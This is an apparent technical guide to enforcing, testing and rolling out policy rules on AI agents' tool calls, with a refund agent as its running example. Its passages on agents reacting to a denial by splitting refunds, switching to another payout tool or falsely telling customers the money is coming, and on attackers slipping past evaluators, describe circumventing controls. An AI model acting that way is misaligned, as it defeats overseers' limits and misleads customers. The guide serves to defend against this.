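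However, p can change during an outage. If people learn that the agents skip the check whenever the server is down, more of them will ask for refunds they shouldn't get. With p at 10%, failing closed is cheaper if a delay costs less than about $78. The company could also queue valid-looking refunds until the server is back, or let agents pay up to $20 without a verdict. Developers would have to build either option into the agent before the outage.

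Failing open usually makes sense for a read-only lookup, such as finding out where a parcel is, because the customer gets an answer and nothing changes in the database. But if the lookup returns another customer's bank details, the company can't take them back. So the choice should depend on how sensitive the data is, even if the tool can't change anything. The *Fail-closed behavior guide* of a small open-source project takes a stricter approach, in which a tool doesn't run if the gateway returns anything other than a normal success code.

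An emergency shutdown is different because stopping is the safe action. Suppose the agent can call a tool named `stop_refunds` when it sees signs of fraud. If the policy server is down and the tool fails closed, the fraud continues. If it fails open, the worst outcome is that valid refunds stop until a person turns them back on. This tool should fail open and alert someone immediately.

Sometimes an operations team has to shut down its agents. It might publish a rule that denies every tool call, but the rule can't reach the agents if the policy service is down. Agents that keep a snapshot of the old policy would continue to follow it. The company needs another way to stop them, such as canceling the password they use for the payment system.

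### Why Microsoft and Google disagree

Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a design decision from April 10, requires the company's agent policy engine to fail closed. If an unexpected error occurs while the engine applies a rule, the engine denies the action, and developers have no setting to change this. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification extends the principle to human approvals, so an action that needs one doesn't go ahead if no approval system is available.

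Microsoft's main reason for failing closed is that an attacker might cause errors on purpose. If the refund agent failed open, a customer who found a message that crashed the evaluator could get any refund they liked. Microsoft accepts that a mistake in a policy will block legitimate actions until someone fixes it. But it argues that these blocks give "immediate, visible feedback", while an agent that fails open may keep making mistakes without anyone noticing.

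After its outage, Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that requests can still go through when one check fails.

The disagreement arises partly because the checks protect different things. The check that crashed was for quotas, and a customer who exceeds a quota for 40 minutes probably harms Google far less than a global outage does. But Service Control also checks whether requests are authorized, and Google presumably doesn't want unauthorized requests to go through whenever that check fails. Google doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of check in its short statement.

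Google's experience also weakens Microsoft's argument about feedback. The errors were visible, and Google's engineers found the cause in ten minutes, but customers still had to wait at least another half hour. Fast feedback is useful only if a company can act on it quickly and tolerate blocked work in the meantime.

Under Cloudflare's plan after December 5, if a new configuration file is corrupt or too large, its software will log the error and either return to a known-good state or let traffic through without a score. For some services, customers will probably be able to choose whether the service fails open or closed.

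Returning to the last working policy resolves much of the dispute when the current one is broken. If the finance team publishes a blank limit, the decision point can reject it and keep the $1,000 limit, so refunds continue and still get checked. If the evaluator fails on a single refund, there is no earlier verdict to return to, so denying that refund is safer. Microsoft's record treats a text pattern that won't compile the same way as a malformed request. Its argument about attackers is strong for the request, which a customer can influence, but weaker for the pattern, which normally only policy writers can change.

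Keeping the old policy can still be unsafe. If the finance team lowered the limit to stop fraud, keeping the old $1,000 limit lets the fraud continue while the team believes the lower one is in force. Agent Control's clients have the same weakness, since they keep the previous snapshot after a failed refresh. In both cases, someone has to get an alert that the new policy isn't in force.

A program can handle the same broken policy differently depending on how it runs. agentctl is a tool for controlling coding agents. If its policy file is malformed, it reports an error and stops in most modes. But when it runs as a hook for Anthropic's Claude Code, it fails open, meaning it lets the agent's actions proceed, and writes the error to its diagnostic output. A developer who doesn't read that output could think the policy still applies.

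### Errors that look like answers

Deny rules are supposed to fail closed, meaning they block the action if an error occurs. But issue 199, a proposal on Agent Control's public tracker, describes three evaluators that each had their own error setting, which defaulted to "allow": Cisco AI Defense, Galileo's Luna-2 and Yelp's detect-secrets, which looks for passwords and keys in text.

Suppose the refund company uses detect-secrets to stop its agent from emailing passwords, and the evaluator times out. With the default setting, it returns "no match", as if it had read the email and found nothing, and the email goes out. With the setting at "deny", it returns a match, which blocks the email, but the log then records a password that may not exist. Agent Control's server can fail closed when an evaluator reports an error, but detect-secrets doesn't report one in either case.

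Cloudflare's old software made a similar mistake when it gave every request a score of zero. The rules that used these scores should have had a way to distinguish a missing score from a low one.

The proposal moves the choice from the evaluator to the rule. Every rule would get a setting, `on_evaluation_error`, with the value `fail_open` or `fail_closed`, and `fail_closed` would be the default. If an evaluator failed, the server would always list the error separately and tell the agent what to do:

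| The rule's normal action | Evaluator fails, `fail_open` | Evaluator fails, `fail_closed` |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Record the error, don't block | Block |
| Steer | Record the error, don't block | Block |
| Observe (record only) | Record the error, don't block | Record the error, don't block |

A steer rule that fails closed has to block the action, because without a result the server has no reliable guidance to give the model.

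The proposal also changes how the server handles rules with several tests. Suppose a rule denies an email if detect-secrets finds a password or a text pattern finds a credit card number. At the time of the proposal, the server stopped at the first error. If detect-secrets reported a timeout and the rule failed open, the server would never run the pattern, and an email with a card number would go out. Under the proposal, the server would run both tests and treat an error as final only if the other result didn't settle the matter:

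| One test fails and the other returns | Joined by "or" | Joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Error |
| No match | Error | No match |

The server can't reverse an error, so "not" followed by a failed test is also an error.

A setting on each rule suits a company with a mixture of tools better than Microsoft's design does. The refund company could let parcel lookups fail open while refunds fail closed. But someone might switch the refund rule to `fail_open` during an outage and forget to switch it back, a mistake that Microsoft's design makes impossible.

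The new setting and its default apply only to errors that happen while the server evaluates a rule. If an agent couldn't reach the server at all, the agent's own code would still have to decide what to do.

### When an upgrade changes the verdicts

Installing the change from issue 199 could alter what agents may do, even if nobody edited a rule. A rule that relied on the old default of "allow" would start to fail closed. Under the proposal, the upgrade avoids this by inspecting each stored rule and preserving its behavior. If a rule has several tests with different settings, the strictest setting applies.

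The company would also have to upgrade the server and the agents' packages together, because the existing package blocks an action whenever the server lists any error. If the company upgraded the server first, an error in a rule meant only to record events could stop a refund.

It is unclear whether the project has adopted the proposal, which calls for a new major version. Splunk asks for version 7 packages, which are newer than the launch version but may not include this change. A company can check by making an evaluator time out in a test environment and seeing whether the agent proceeds.

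### Failing open with a warning

Arcjet, which sells security checks for software, combines both approaches, according to its *Agent guards testing and reference*. If a developer calls its service directly and the check can't finish, Arcjet returns "allow" with a marker that the check failed open. The developer's code is supposed to look for both a denial and this marker. If it looks only for a denial, the refund company's agent will pay a $700 refund whenever Arcjet exceeds its default time limit of two seconds.

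Arcjet's add-ons for agent frameworks do the reverse. By default, they don't run the tool unless the check finishes, but a developer can change this. Two agents at the same company could therefore respond differently to the same outage, depending on how their developers connected them.

A forgotten line of code can have the same effect as an outage. Arcjet lets developers register the connection to its service once and then request checks from anywhere in the program. If they never register it, every check returns "allow" with a marker that Arcjet tells developers to read as "policy did not run".

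Arcjet's limit on request size is a concrete example of Microsoft's worry about attackers. Its service rejects requests larger than 1 megabyte, and a rejected request fails open, so without a precaution, anyone who could make a request large enough could avoid the check. Arcjet's software therefore discards some of the descriptive data in a request once that data exceeds 768 kilobytes.

### If someone takes over the control plane

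Failing closed offers little protection against an intruder who controls the policy service, because the service still returns valid verdicts, which the intruder now chooses.

Someone who could edit the rules could raise the refund limit for every agent or block all refunds to disrupt the business. They could also misuse steer rules, which send text to the model, to influence what agents try to do. If the server decides whether to allow each call, it also receives the call's details, so an intruder might copy customers' data without changing any rule, while the agents behave normally.

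Fast updates to safety rules let the finance team respond quickly to a wave of fraud, but they are equally useful to an intruder, because a single edit can take effect without the review and release that a code change needs.

The company can't rely on the service's own records to detect this, because whoever controls the service may be able to alter them. The company could keep a copy of the approved rules elsewhere and regularly compare it with the rules that agents apply. The payment system also has an independent record of every refund, so a sudden increase in refunds above $500 would show that something was wrong.

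The company can limit the damage by setting a ceiling on each refund in the payment system, where the policy service can't change it. If the ceiling is $1,000, an intruder could raise the limit from $500 to $1,000 but no further. Even so, 200 processes that each paid two $1,000 refunds a minute would cost the company $400,000 a minute. The payment system also needs a cap on the total paid in an hour, set a little above what the company refunds in its busiest hours.

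## How is a policy change tested, rolled out and reversed?

The refund company enforces its $1,000 limit at AWS's gateway with a single Cedar permit, and the finance team wants to lower the limit to $500. Before applying the new limit to every customer, the team can check the rule against a description of the tools, compare the old and new policies by logic, and replay past refund calls. It can then run the rule in shadow mode, evaluating it on live calls without enforcing it, before enforcing it for a few customers.

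### Checks before anyone uses the rule

AgentCore first checks the rule against a schema, a machine-readable list of what a rule may refer to. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore generates the schema from the gateway's list of tools. If someone types `refnd` as the tool's name, AgentCore rejects the rule. Cedar's schemas also include the type of each input, so validation can catch a rule that compares the amount with text. It can't catch a wrong limit, such as $5,000 or $50, or a rule in dollars for a tool that counts in cents.

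A second set of checks looks for faulty logic, and AWS's *Policy create and update* describes two settings for it. With `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, AgentCore examines the new rule together with every existing one and rejects it if it is overly permissive, overly restrictive or ineffective. With `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, only the schema check runs. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of what the logical checks find:

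- A permit covers orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, so it allows every order.
- A permit requires the customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", so it never allows anything. The author meant "or".
- A permit lets gold customers have refunds under $100, but a forbid blocks their refunds under $500, so the permit has no effect.

People could easily miss the last mistake because each rule looks sensible by itself. But a permit for refunds up to $5,000 would probably pass, since it allows some refunds and not others.

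AgentCore replies to the request before it finishes these checks. The first reply gives the rule's status as "CREATING", which later changes to "ACTIVE" or "CREATE_FAILED". A finance employee who reads only the first reply might not find out if the rule never takes effect.

### Comparing two policies for every possible refund

A tester can try refunds of $400, $700 and $1,400, but a mistake may affect only requests that nobody tries. Cedar Analysis, an open-source toolkit from AWS, covers all of them. As AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains, it translates policies into formulas for a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist. For the new limit, there are two questions:

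1. Can the new policy allow a refund that the old one denies? The amount would have to be at most 500 and also above 1,000, which is impossible.
2. Can the old policy allow a refund that the new one denies? The amount would have to be at most 1,000 and above 500, which is possible, for example at $501.

If the answers are "no" and then "yes", the new policy is less permissive. If they are "yes" and then "no", it is more permissive. If both are "no", the policies are equivalent, and if both are "yes", they are incomparable. Cedar's analysis library can also return a concrete example, such as the $501 refund. AWS has proved that the translation into formulas is correct, so the result should hold for every request.

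The results for several versions of the finance team's edit would be:

| Change | Result | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the permit to $500 | Less permissive | The limit went down |
| Keep the old permit and add a forbid above $500 | Less permissive | The limit went down |
| Keep the old permit and add a permit up to $500 | Equivalent | The change does nothing |
| Edit the permit to $5,000 by mistake | More permissive | The limit went up |
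| Edit the permit to $50 by mistake | Less permissive | Nothing is obviously wrong |
| Edit the permit to $500 but lose its condition that the customer is logged in | Incomparable | Something besides the limit changed |

The comparison is most useful when an edit does the opposite of what it seems to do. In one of AWS's examples, a rule grants bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The comparison reports "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the edit didn't touch.

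A bad policy can still pass a correct comparison. Limits of $500 and $50 get the same result, and the solver has no information about how many customers buy $700 laptops or how much fraud the company suffers. Likewise, "equivalent" means only that the new policy is as good or as bad as the old one. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant".

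The method also depends on Cedar being a small language without loops. A solver can't analyze a classifier model this way, so rules that use a classifier need tests on real calls.

### Replaying yesterday's refunds

If the company records its agents' 576,000 refund calls a day, it can replay a day's calls against the new policy without affecting any customer:

1. Collect each call's inputs, any other facts that the rules read, and the verdict.
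2. Run the calls through the old policy. The verdicts should match the recorded ones, and if they don't, the recording lacks something.
3. Run the calls through the new policy and list every call whose verdict changes.

If one call in a hundred falls between the two limits, as assumed earlier, about 5,760 verdicts should change from "allow" to "deny". If someone had set the limit to $50 by mistake, the number would be far higher. Someone in finance should also read a sample of the changed calls, since many might be ordinary refunds for laptops.

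Replay can also expose a rule that needs a field the agents don't send, the kind of mismatch behind CrowdStrike's outage. But it covers only what happened that day, so it won't include a new kind of fraud or the returns after a holiday. A rule that reads a customer's status needs the status at the time of the call, because the customer may have been downgraded since. Rules about a session's history need every call in the session, in order.

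### Two settings with the same name

AgentCore's shadow mode is LOG_ONLY. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* distinguishes between a setting for one rule and a setting for the whole policy engine, AWS's name for the component that holds the rules and decides on calls. Confusing them could be expensive:

| Setting | Existing $1,000 limit | New $500 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new rule is in LOG_ONLY | Enforced | Logged |
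| The engine is in LOG_ONLY | Logged | Logged |

If the company put the engine in LOG_ONLY to try the new limit, it would also suspend the old one. Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, used this mode on a test gateway with a $1,000 limit, and a $2,000 refund went through. The gateway's ordinary log entries for that refund and for a valid $500 one looked alike. Only the trace, a more detailed record that has to be switched on, contained the "DENY". Putting the engine in LOG_ONLY makes sense for a new gateway that has never enforced anything, but not for one that already protects payments.

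The status labels can also be misleading. In AWS's sample output, a rule in LOG_ONLY mode still has the status "ACTIVE", which here means only that the rule exists and works.

The finance team also has to choose the right kind of rule to shadow. AgentCore evaluates each shadowed rule alongside the enforced ones and counts a "decision flip" when the shadowed rule would have changed the verdict. If the team shadows a permit up to $500 while the $1,000 permit is in force, there will be no flips, because the $1,000 permit already allows everything the $500 permit would. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. That would be true here, but the limit would also stay at $1,000.

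The team should shadow a forbid above $500 instead:

| Refund | Verdict in force | Does the forbid match? | Decision flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | Allow | No | No |
| $700 | Allow | Yes | Yes |
| $1,400 | Deny | Yes | No |

There should be about 5,760 flips a day, as in the replay, and zero flips would mean the rule wasn't working. AWS's advice to look for zero suits a rule against something that valid calls never contain.

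AgentCore also evaluates each shadowed rule separately from the others. If the team plans to introduce a new forbid rule and a new permit rule together, neither trial shows how the two would work together.

### What the agent does after a denial

Shadow mode never denies a call, so it can't show how often the model will respond well or badly to a denial. The $700 refund goes through and the conversation ends. Once the company enforces the limit, the model receives an error instead. It might then hand the customer to a person, as the company hopes, but it might also repeat the call, split the refund into two of $350, try `goodwill_payment`, or tell the customer that the money is on its way.

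The shadow results suggested that the policy would deny 5,760 calls a day. If half the agents split their refunds, it would stop only half that many payments. If the agents instead retried every denied call twice, the log would record 17,280 denials a day.

Retries can also use up limits set by other rules. Arcjet evaluates every rule on each call, so a call that one rule denies still counts toward another rule's limit on calls per customer. An agent that requests a $700 refund several times could reach that limit and then be unable to make a valid $400 refund.

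Rules that depend on a session's history have a similar problem. AWS's language for these rules is Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the session's history contains a "response" when a permitted action completes and an "error" when a policy denies an action. For example, a rule might permit a confirmation email only after a completed refund. While the $500 limit is in shadow mode, a $700 refund completes and the email goes out. Under enforcement, the limit denies the refund, which is recorded as an error, so the email rule denies the email too. The shadow results don't include this second denial.

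AWS's pages are unclear about whether denied calls count toward a limit on attempts. *Authoring temporal policies* describes a "request" event as one for "each authorized request", but the post by AWS's scientists counts refunds that the policy denied. If denied calls don't count, a limit of three attempts won't stop an agent from retrying them forever. A company can test this limit by attempting four refunds that another rule denies and then a valid one, which will be blocked if denied calls count.

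The company therefore needs a test environment that enforces the limit while simulated customers ask for $700 refunds. It should check that the refund function doesn't run and see what the agent does next. Arcjet says its own shadow mode doesn't replace testing that a live denial stops the action. Its in-memory test client can't show this either, because it runs no rules.

The test should include the code that handles policy denials. AWS lists a denial under HTTP status code 403, but Jinno got 200 when testing the preview, so code written for one may mishandle the other.

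### How many shadow calls are enough for a model?

A rule that compares a refund with $500 always gives the same result for the same amount, but a rule that relies on a model can be wrong in ways nobody foresees. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced model-based rules in June. Suppose the refund company uses one to score the written reason on each refund call for hidden instructions, and blocks the call if the score is above 0.7.

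AWS recommends running a rule like this in shadow mode for days or weeks, then using the scores to choose the threshold. If the company has calls that people have labeled harmless or malicious, it can calculate how many attacks the rule would catch at each threshold and how many of its blocks would be correct. Otherwise, AWS suggests having people judge samples of calls with high, middling and low scores.

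The company might then shadow the rule on 3,000 calls and find no wrong blocks. That sounds reassuring, but it leaves room for a lot of errors. If the true rate of wrong blocks is q and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing none in n calls is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately:

q ≈ 3 / n

For 3,000 calls, q is about 0.1%. At 576,000 calls a day, the rule could wrongly block as many as 576 refunds a day and still have had about a 5% chance of no wrongful blocks in the trial. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but a trial of 3,000 calls is too small to establish that.

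| Wrong blocks found | Shadow calls | 95% upper bound | Wrong blocks a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 576 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.16% | About 910 |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% | About 58 |
| 0 | 172,800 | 0.0017% | 10 |

The fleet makes 172,800 refund calls in a little over seven hours, so collecting enough of them is easy. People need to read only the calls the rule would have blocked, because only those can be wrong blocks.

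Making the calls independent is harder. The fleet makes 3,000 calls in seven and a half minutes, and such a short period isn't a fair sample of the month. An agent that retries also produces several nearly identical calls. If the 3,000 calls came from 1,000 conversations and the calls within each were nearly identical, the bound would be about 0.3%, or 1,728 wrong blocks a day. A better test spreads the sample over several weeks and counts conversations rather than calls.

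Missed attacks are even harder to measure. If one call in a thousand contains hidden instructions, 3,000 calls include about three attacks. By the same calculation, a rule that caught all three could still miss up to 63% of such attacks. The company would do better to test the rule on a separate collection of known attacks, though that won't include attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### Enforcing the limit for a few customers first

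A staged rollout is the first step that exposes real customers to the new limit. It is better to divide the rollout by customer, for example starting with those whose account numbers end in 00, than by agent process. If the company enforced the limit on only two of its 200 agent processes, customers could avoid it by opening another chat.

AgentCore's rules can read tags from the login token that comes with a call, which the model can't alter. If the company adds each customer's group to that token, the rule could be:

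```
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("rollout_group") &&
  principal.getTag("rollout_group") == "first" &&
  context.input.amount > 500
};
```

With 1% of customers in the group, the agents make about 5,760 refund calls a day under the new limit and get about 58 denials for amounts between $500 and $1,000. Someone can read all 58 conversations in an afternoon and see what the agents did next. If use of `goodwill_payment` doubles in this group and stays flat among the other 99% of customers, the new limit is the likely cause.

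Even if none of the 58 agents turned to `goodwill_payment`, agents could still do so after about 5% of denials, or nearly 300 times a day across the fleet. The company can look for rarer reactions by widening the group to 10% and then to half. Some problems will appear only at full scale, such as a queue of refunds too long for the supervisors to handle. Others take weeks to appear, such as customers not coming back.

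Dogwood rules need extra care during a rollout. When someone adds or updates a rule about session history, AgentCore ends the open sessions that such rules govern, and the next call in each one fails with a conflict error. The new session starts with an empty history, so the total for a customer who has already received $450 returns to zero. The company would reset these totals each time it edited such a rule to widen the group.

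A Dogwood rule in LOG_ONLY may still affect callers, although AWS promises that a rule in this mode "can never change what your callers experience". AWS makes no exception for LOG_ONLY when it describes how sessions end. An engine with a session-history rule also rejects calls without a session identifier. The company should therefore add its first such rule in a test environment, even if it only wants to observe the results.

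Once the rollout to the first groups has gone well, the company removes the group condition so that the limit applies to everyone. AWS says changes take a few seconds to affect the gateway's decisions. The company can then test the limit by trying a $501 refund on a test account, which should fail. The payment system's records are a better long-term check, since they should show no new automatic refunds above $500, whichever tool the agent uses.

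### When there is no time for all of this

The finance team might discover at 2 a.m. on a Sunday that fraudsters are collecting refunds of around $700. Even at the ordinary rate of four unwanted refunds a minute, ten minutes in shadow mode would cost about $28,000. The company could shorten its checks like this:

| Check | Planned change | Emergency reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check | Always | Always, since AgentCore doesn't let anyone skip it |
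| Comparison with the old policy | Always | Always |
| Replay | A month of calls | The last hour, or 24,000 calls |
| Shadow mode | A week | None |
| Staged rollout | Several days | None, because fraudsters would use the other accounts |
| Second person's approval | Before the change | Within a few hours |

The comparison is worth keeping because tired people make mistakes like the one in AWS's discount example, where a rule that looked stricter allowed more. If the result were anything other than "less permissive", the team would know to stop.

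A rule that really is stricter can still do harm. If the team forbids every tool call, the agent can no longer alert a person or use `stop_refunds`, and orders it has canceled but not yet refunded stay unrefunded. A complete ban on `refund` may also change what the agent tries. AWS's gateway removes any tool that the policy would always deny from the list it gives the agent, so the agent would see `goodwill_payment` but not `refund`. The team should therefore check that every other way for the agent to pay out money is blocked too.

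AgentCore's own checks could also block a complete ban on refunds. With `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, it rejects overly restrictive rules, and this ban may count as one. The team would then have to switch to `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` during the emergency. The team should write the rule in advance and find out which setting it needs.

An emergency rule should expire by itself, because people forget about it once the danger has passed. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* says that rules can read the current time, which makes the restriction on comparing dates less of a problem than it was. This condition would end the emergency limit on Monday at 9 a.m. UTC:

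```
when {
  context.input.amount > 500 &&
  context.system.now < datetime("2026-10-12T09:00:00Z")
};
```

At 9 a.m. the limit returns to $1,000, even if the fraud is still going on, so someone should get a reminder an hour earlier and decide whether to extend the rule. Expiry is safer for an emergency permit, such as one that lets agents pay larger refunds after a product recall, because the stricter limit returns if everyone forgets about the permit.

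The review after an emergency change should include the checks that the team skipped. On Monday, somebody can replay the weekend's calls, read a sample of the denied refunds and contact the customers who should have been paid. If emergency changes happen every week, the normal process is probably too slow.

### Reversing the change

In AgentCore, someone can take a rule out of force by moving it back to LOG_ONLY. The rule keeps its name and identifier, and AgentCore continues to log what it would have done. Whether this restores the $1,000 limit depends on how the team lowered it:

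| How the team lowered the limit | Effect of moving that rule to LOG_ONLY |
|---|---|
| It added a forbid above $500 | The $1,000 limit applies again |
| It edited the only permit from $1,000 to $500 | AgentCore denies every refund, because no enforced permit remains |

In the second case, the team has to change the number back to $1,000. Deleting the permit instead would block every refund. Moving the whole engine to LOG_ONLY would be worse, because the gateway would then let through refunds of any size. These differences are easy to forget under pressure, so the team should try the reversal in a test environment before it enforces the new limit. If it keeps the rules in files, it can also save the complete old policy and check that comparing it with the restored one gives the result "equivalent".

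Reversing a policy change affects only later calls. If the refund limit was mistakenly set to $5,000 for six hours, the company has already paid about 1,440 unwanted refunds and can get the money back only by asking the customers or their banks. If the limit was $50 for an hour and 40% of refunds are larger, agents have refused about 9,600 customers, some of whom will have complained in public or left. Agents may also have told customers about a limit that no longer exists, and reversal can't retrieve data that an agent sent outside the company.

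The company can still repair some of the damage if it knows which calls the bad rule affected. It could check which of the 9,600 customers have since received the money another way and automatically pay the rest.

### Reconstructing one decision

A customer may ask in December why the company refused a $700 refund in October. To answer, an investigator needs a record of the decision, such as:

```
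{
  "decision_id": "d-88213",
  "time": "2026-10-07T14:00:10Z",
  "agent_version": "3.2",
  "tool": "refund",
  "input": {"order": "A-2041", "amount": 700},
  "policy_version": 42,
  "rule": "finance-refund-limit",
  "mode": "enforced",
  "verdict": "deny",
  "tool_ran": false
}
```

The investigator also needs a record of the change that created version 42. That record should contain the complete old and new policies, the author, the approver, the reason, the results of the checks and any expiry time. Together, the two records show who set the $500 limit and whether it applied at that moment. The `mode` field matters because a "deny" in shadow mode doesn't stop anything, as Kanno's $2,000 refund shows.

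The company may have to assemble such a record from several places. In Kanno's test, the trace contained the verdict, the mode and a reason, but the refund amount was in the gateway's separate log. An investigator could match the two by a shared identifier. The trace's list of rules that determined the verdict was empty, because Cedar had denied the refund by default. The company therefore has to keep the entire policy that was in force, not just the name of a rule.

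Arcjet's records include the policy's revision, the rule's identifier and mode, and a digest (a short fingerprint of the compiled policy). The result of an ordinary rule doesn't show which of its conditions applied, so an investigator has to work that out from the text of the policy version that matches the digest.

With a complete record, the investigator can run the same request through version 42 again. Cedar gives the same answer to the same request, whatever happened before (InfoQ, 2026), so if the second verdict differs, the record is wrong or lacks something the rule read. Rerunning a Dogwood rule also requires the session's history up to that call. For a rule that uses a model, the company should keep the model's version, its score and the threshold, because running the model again may not give the same score.
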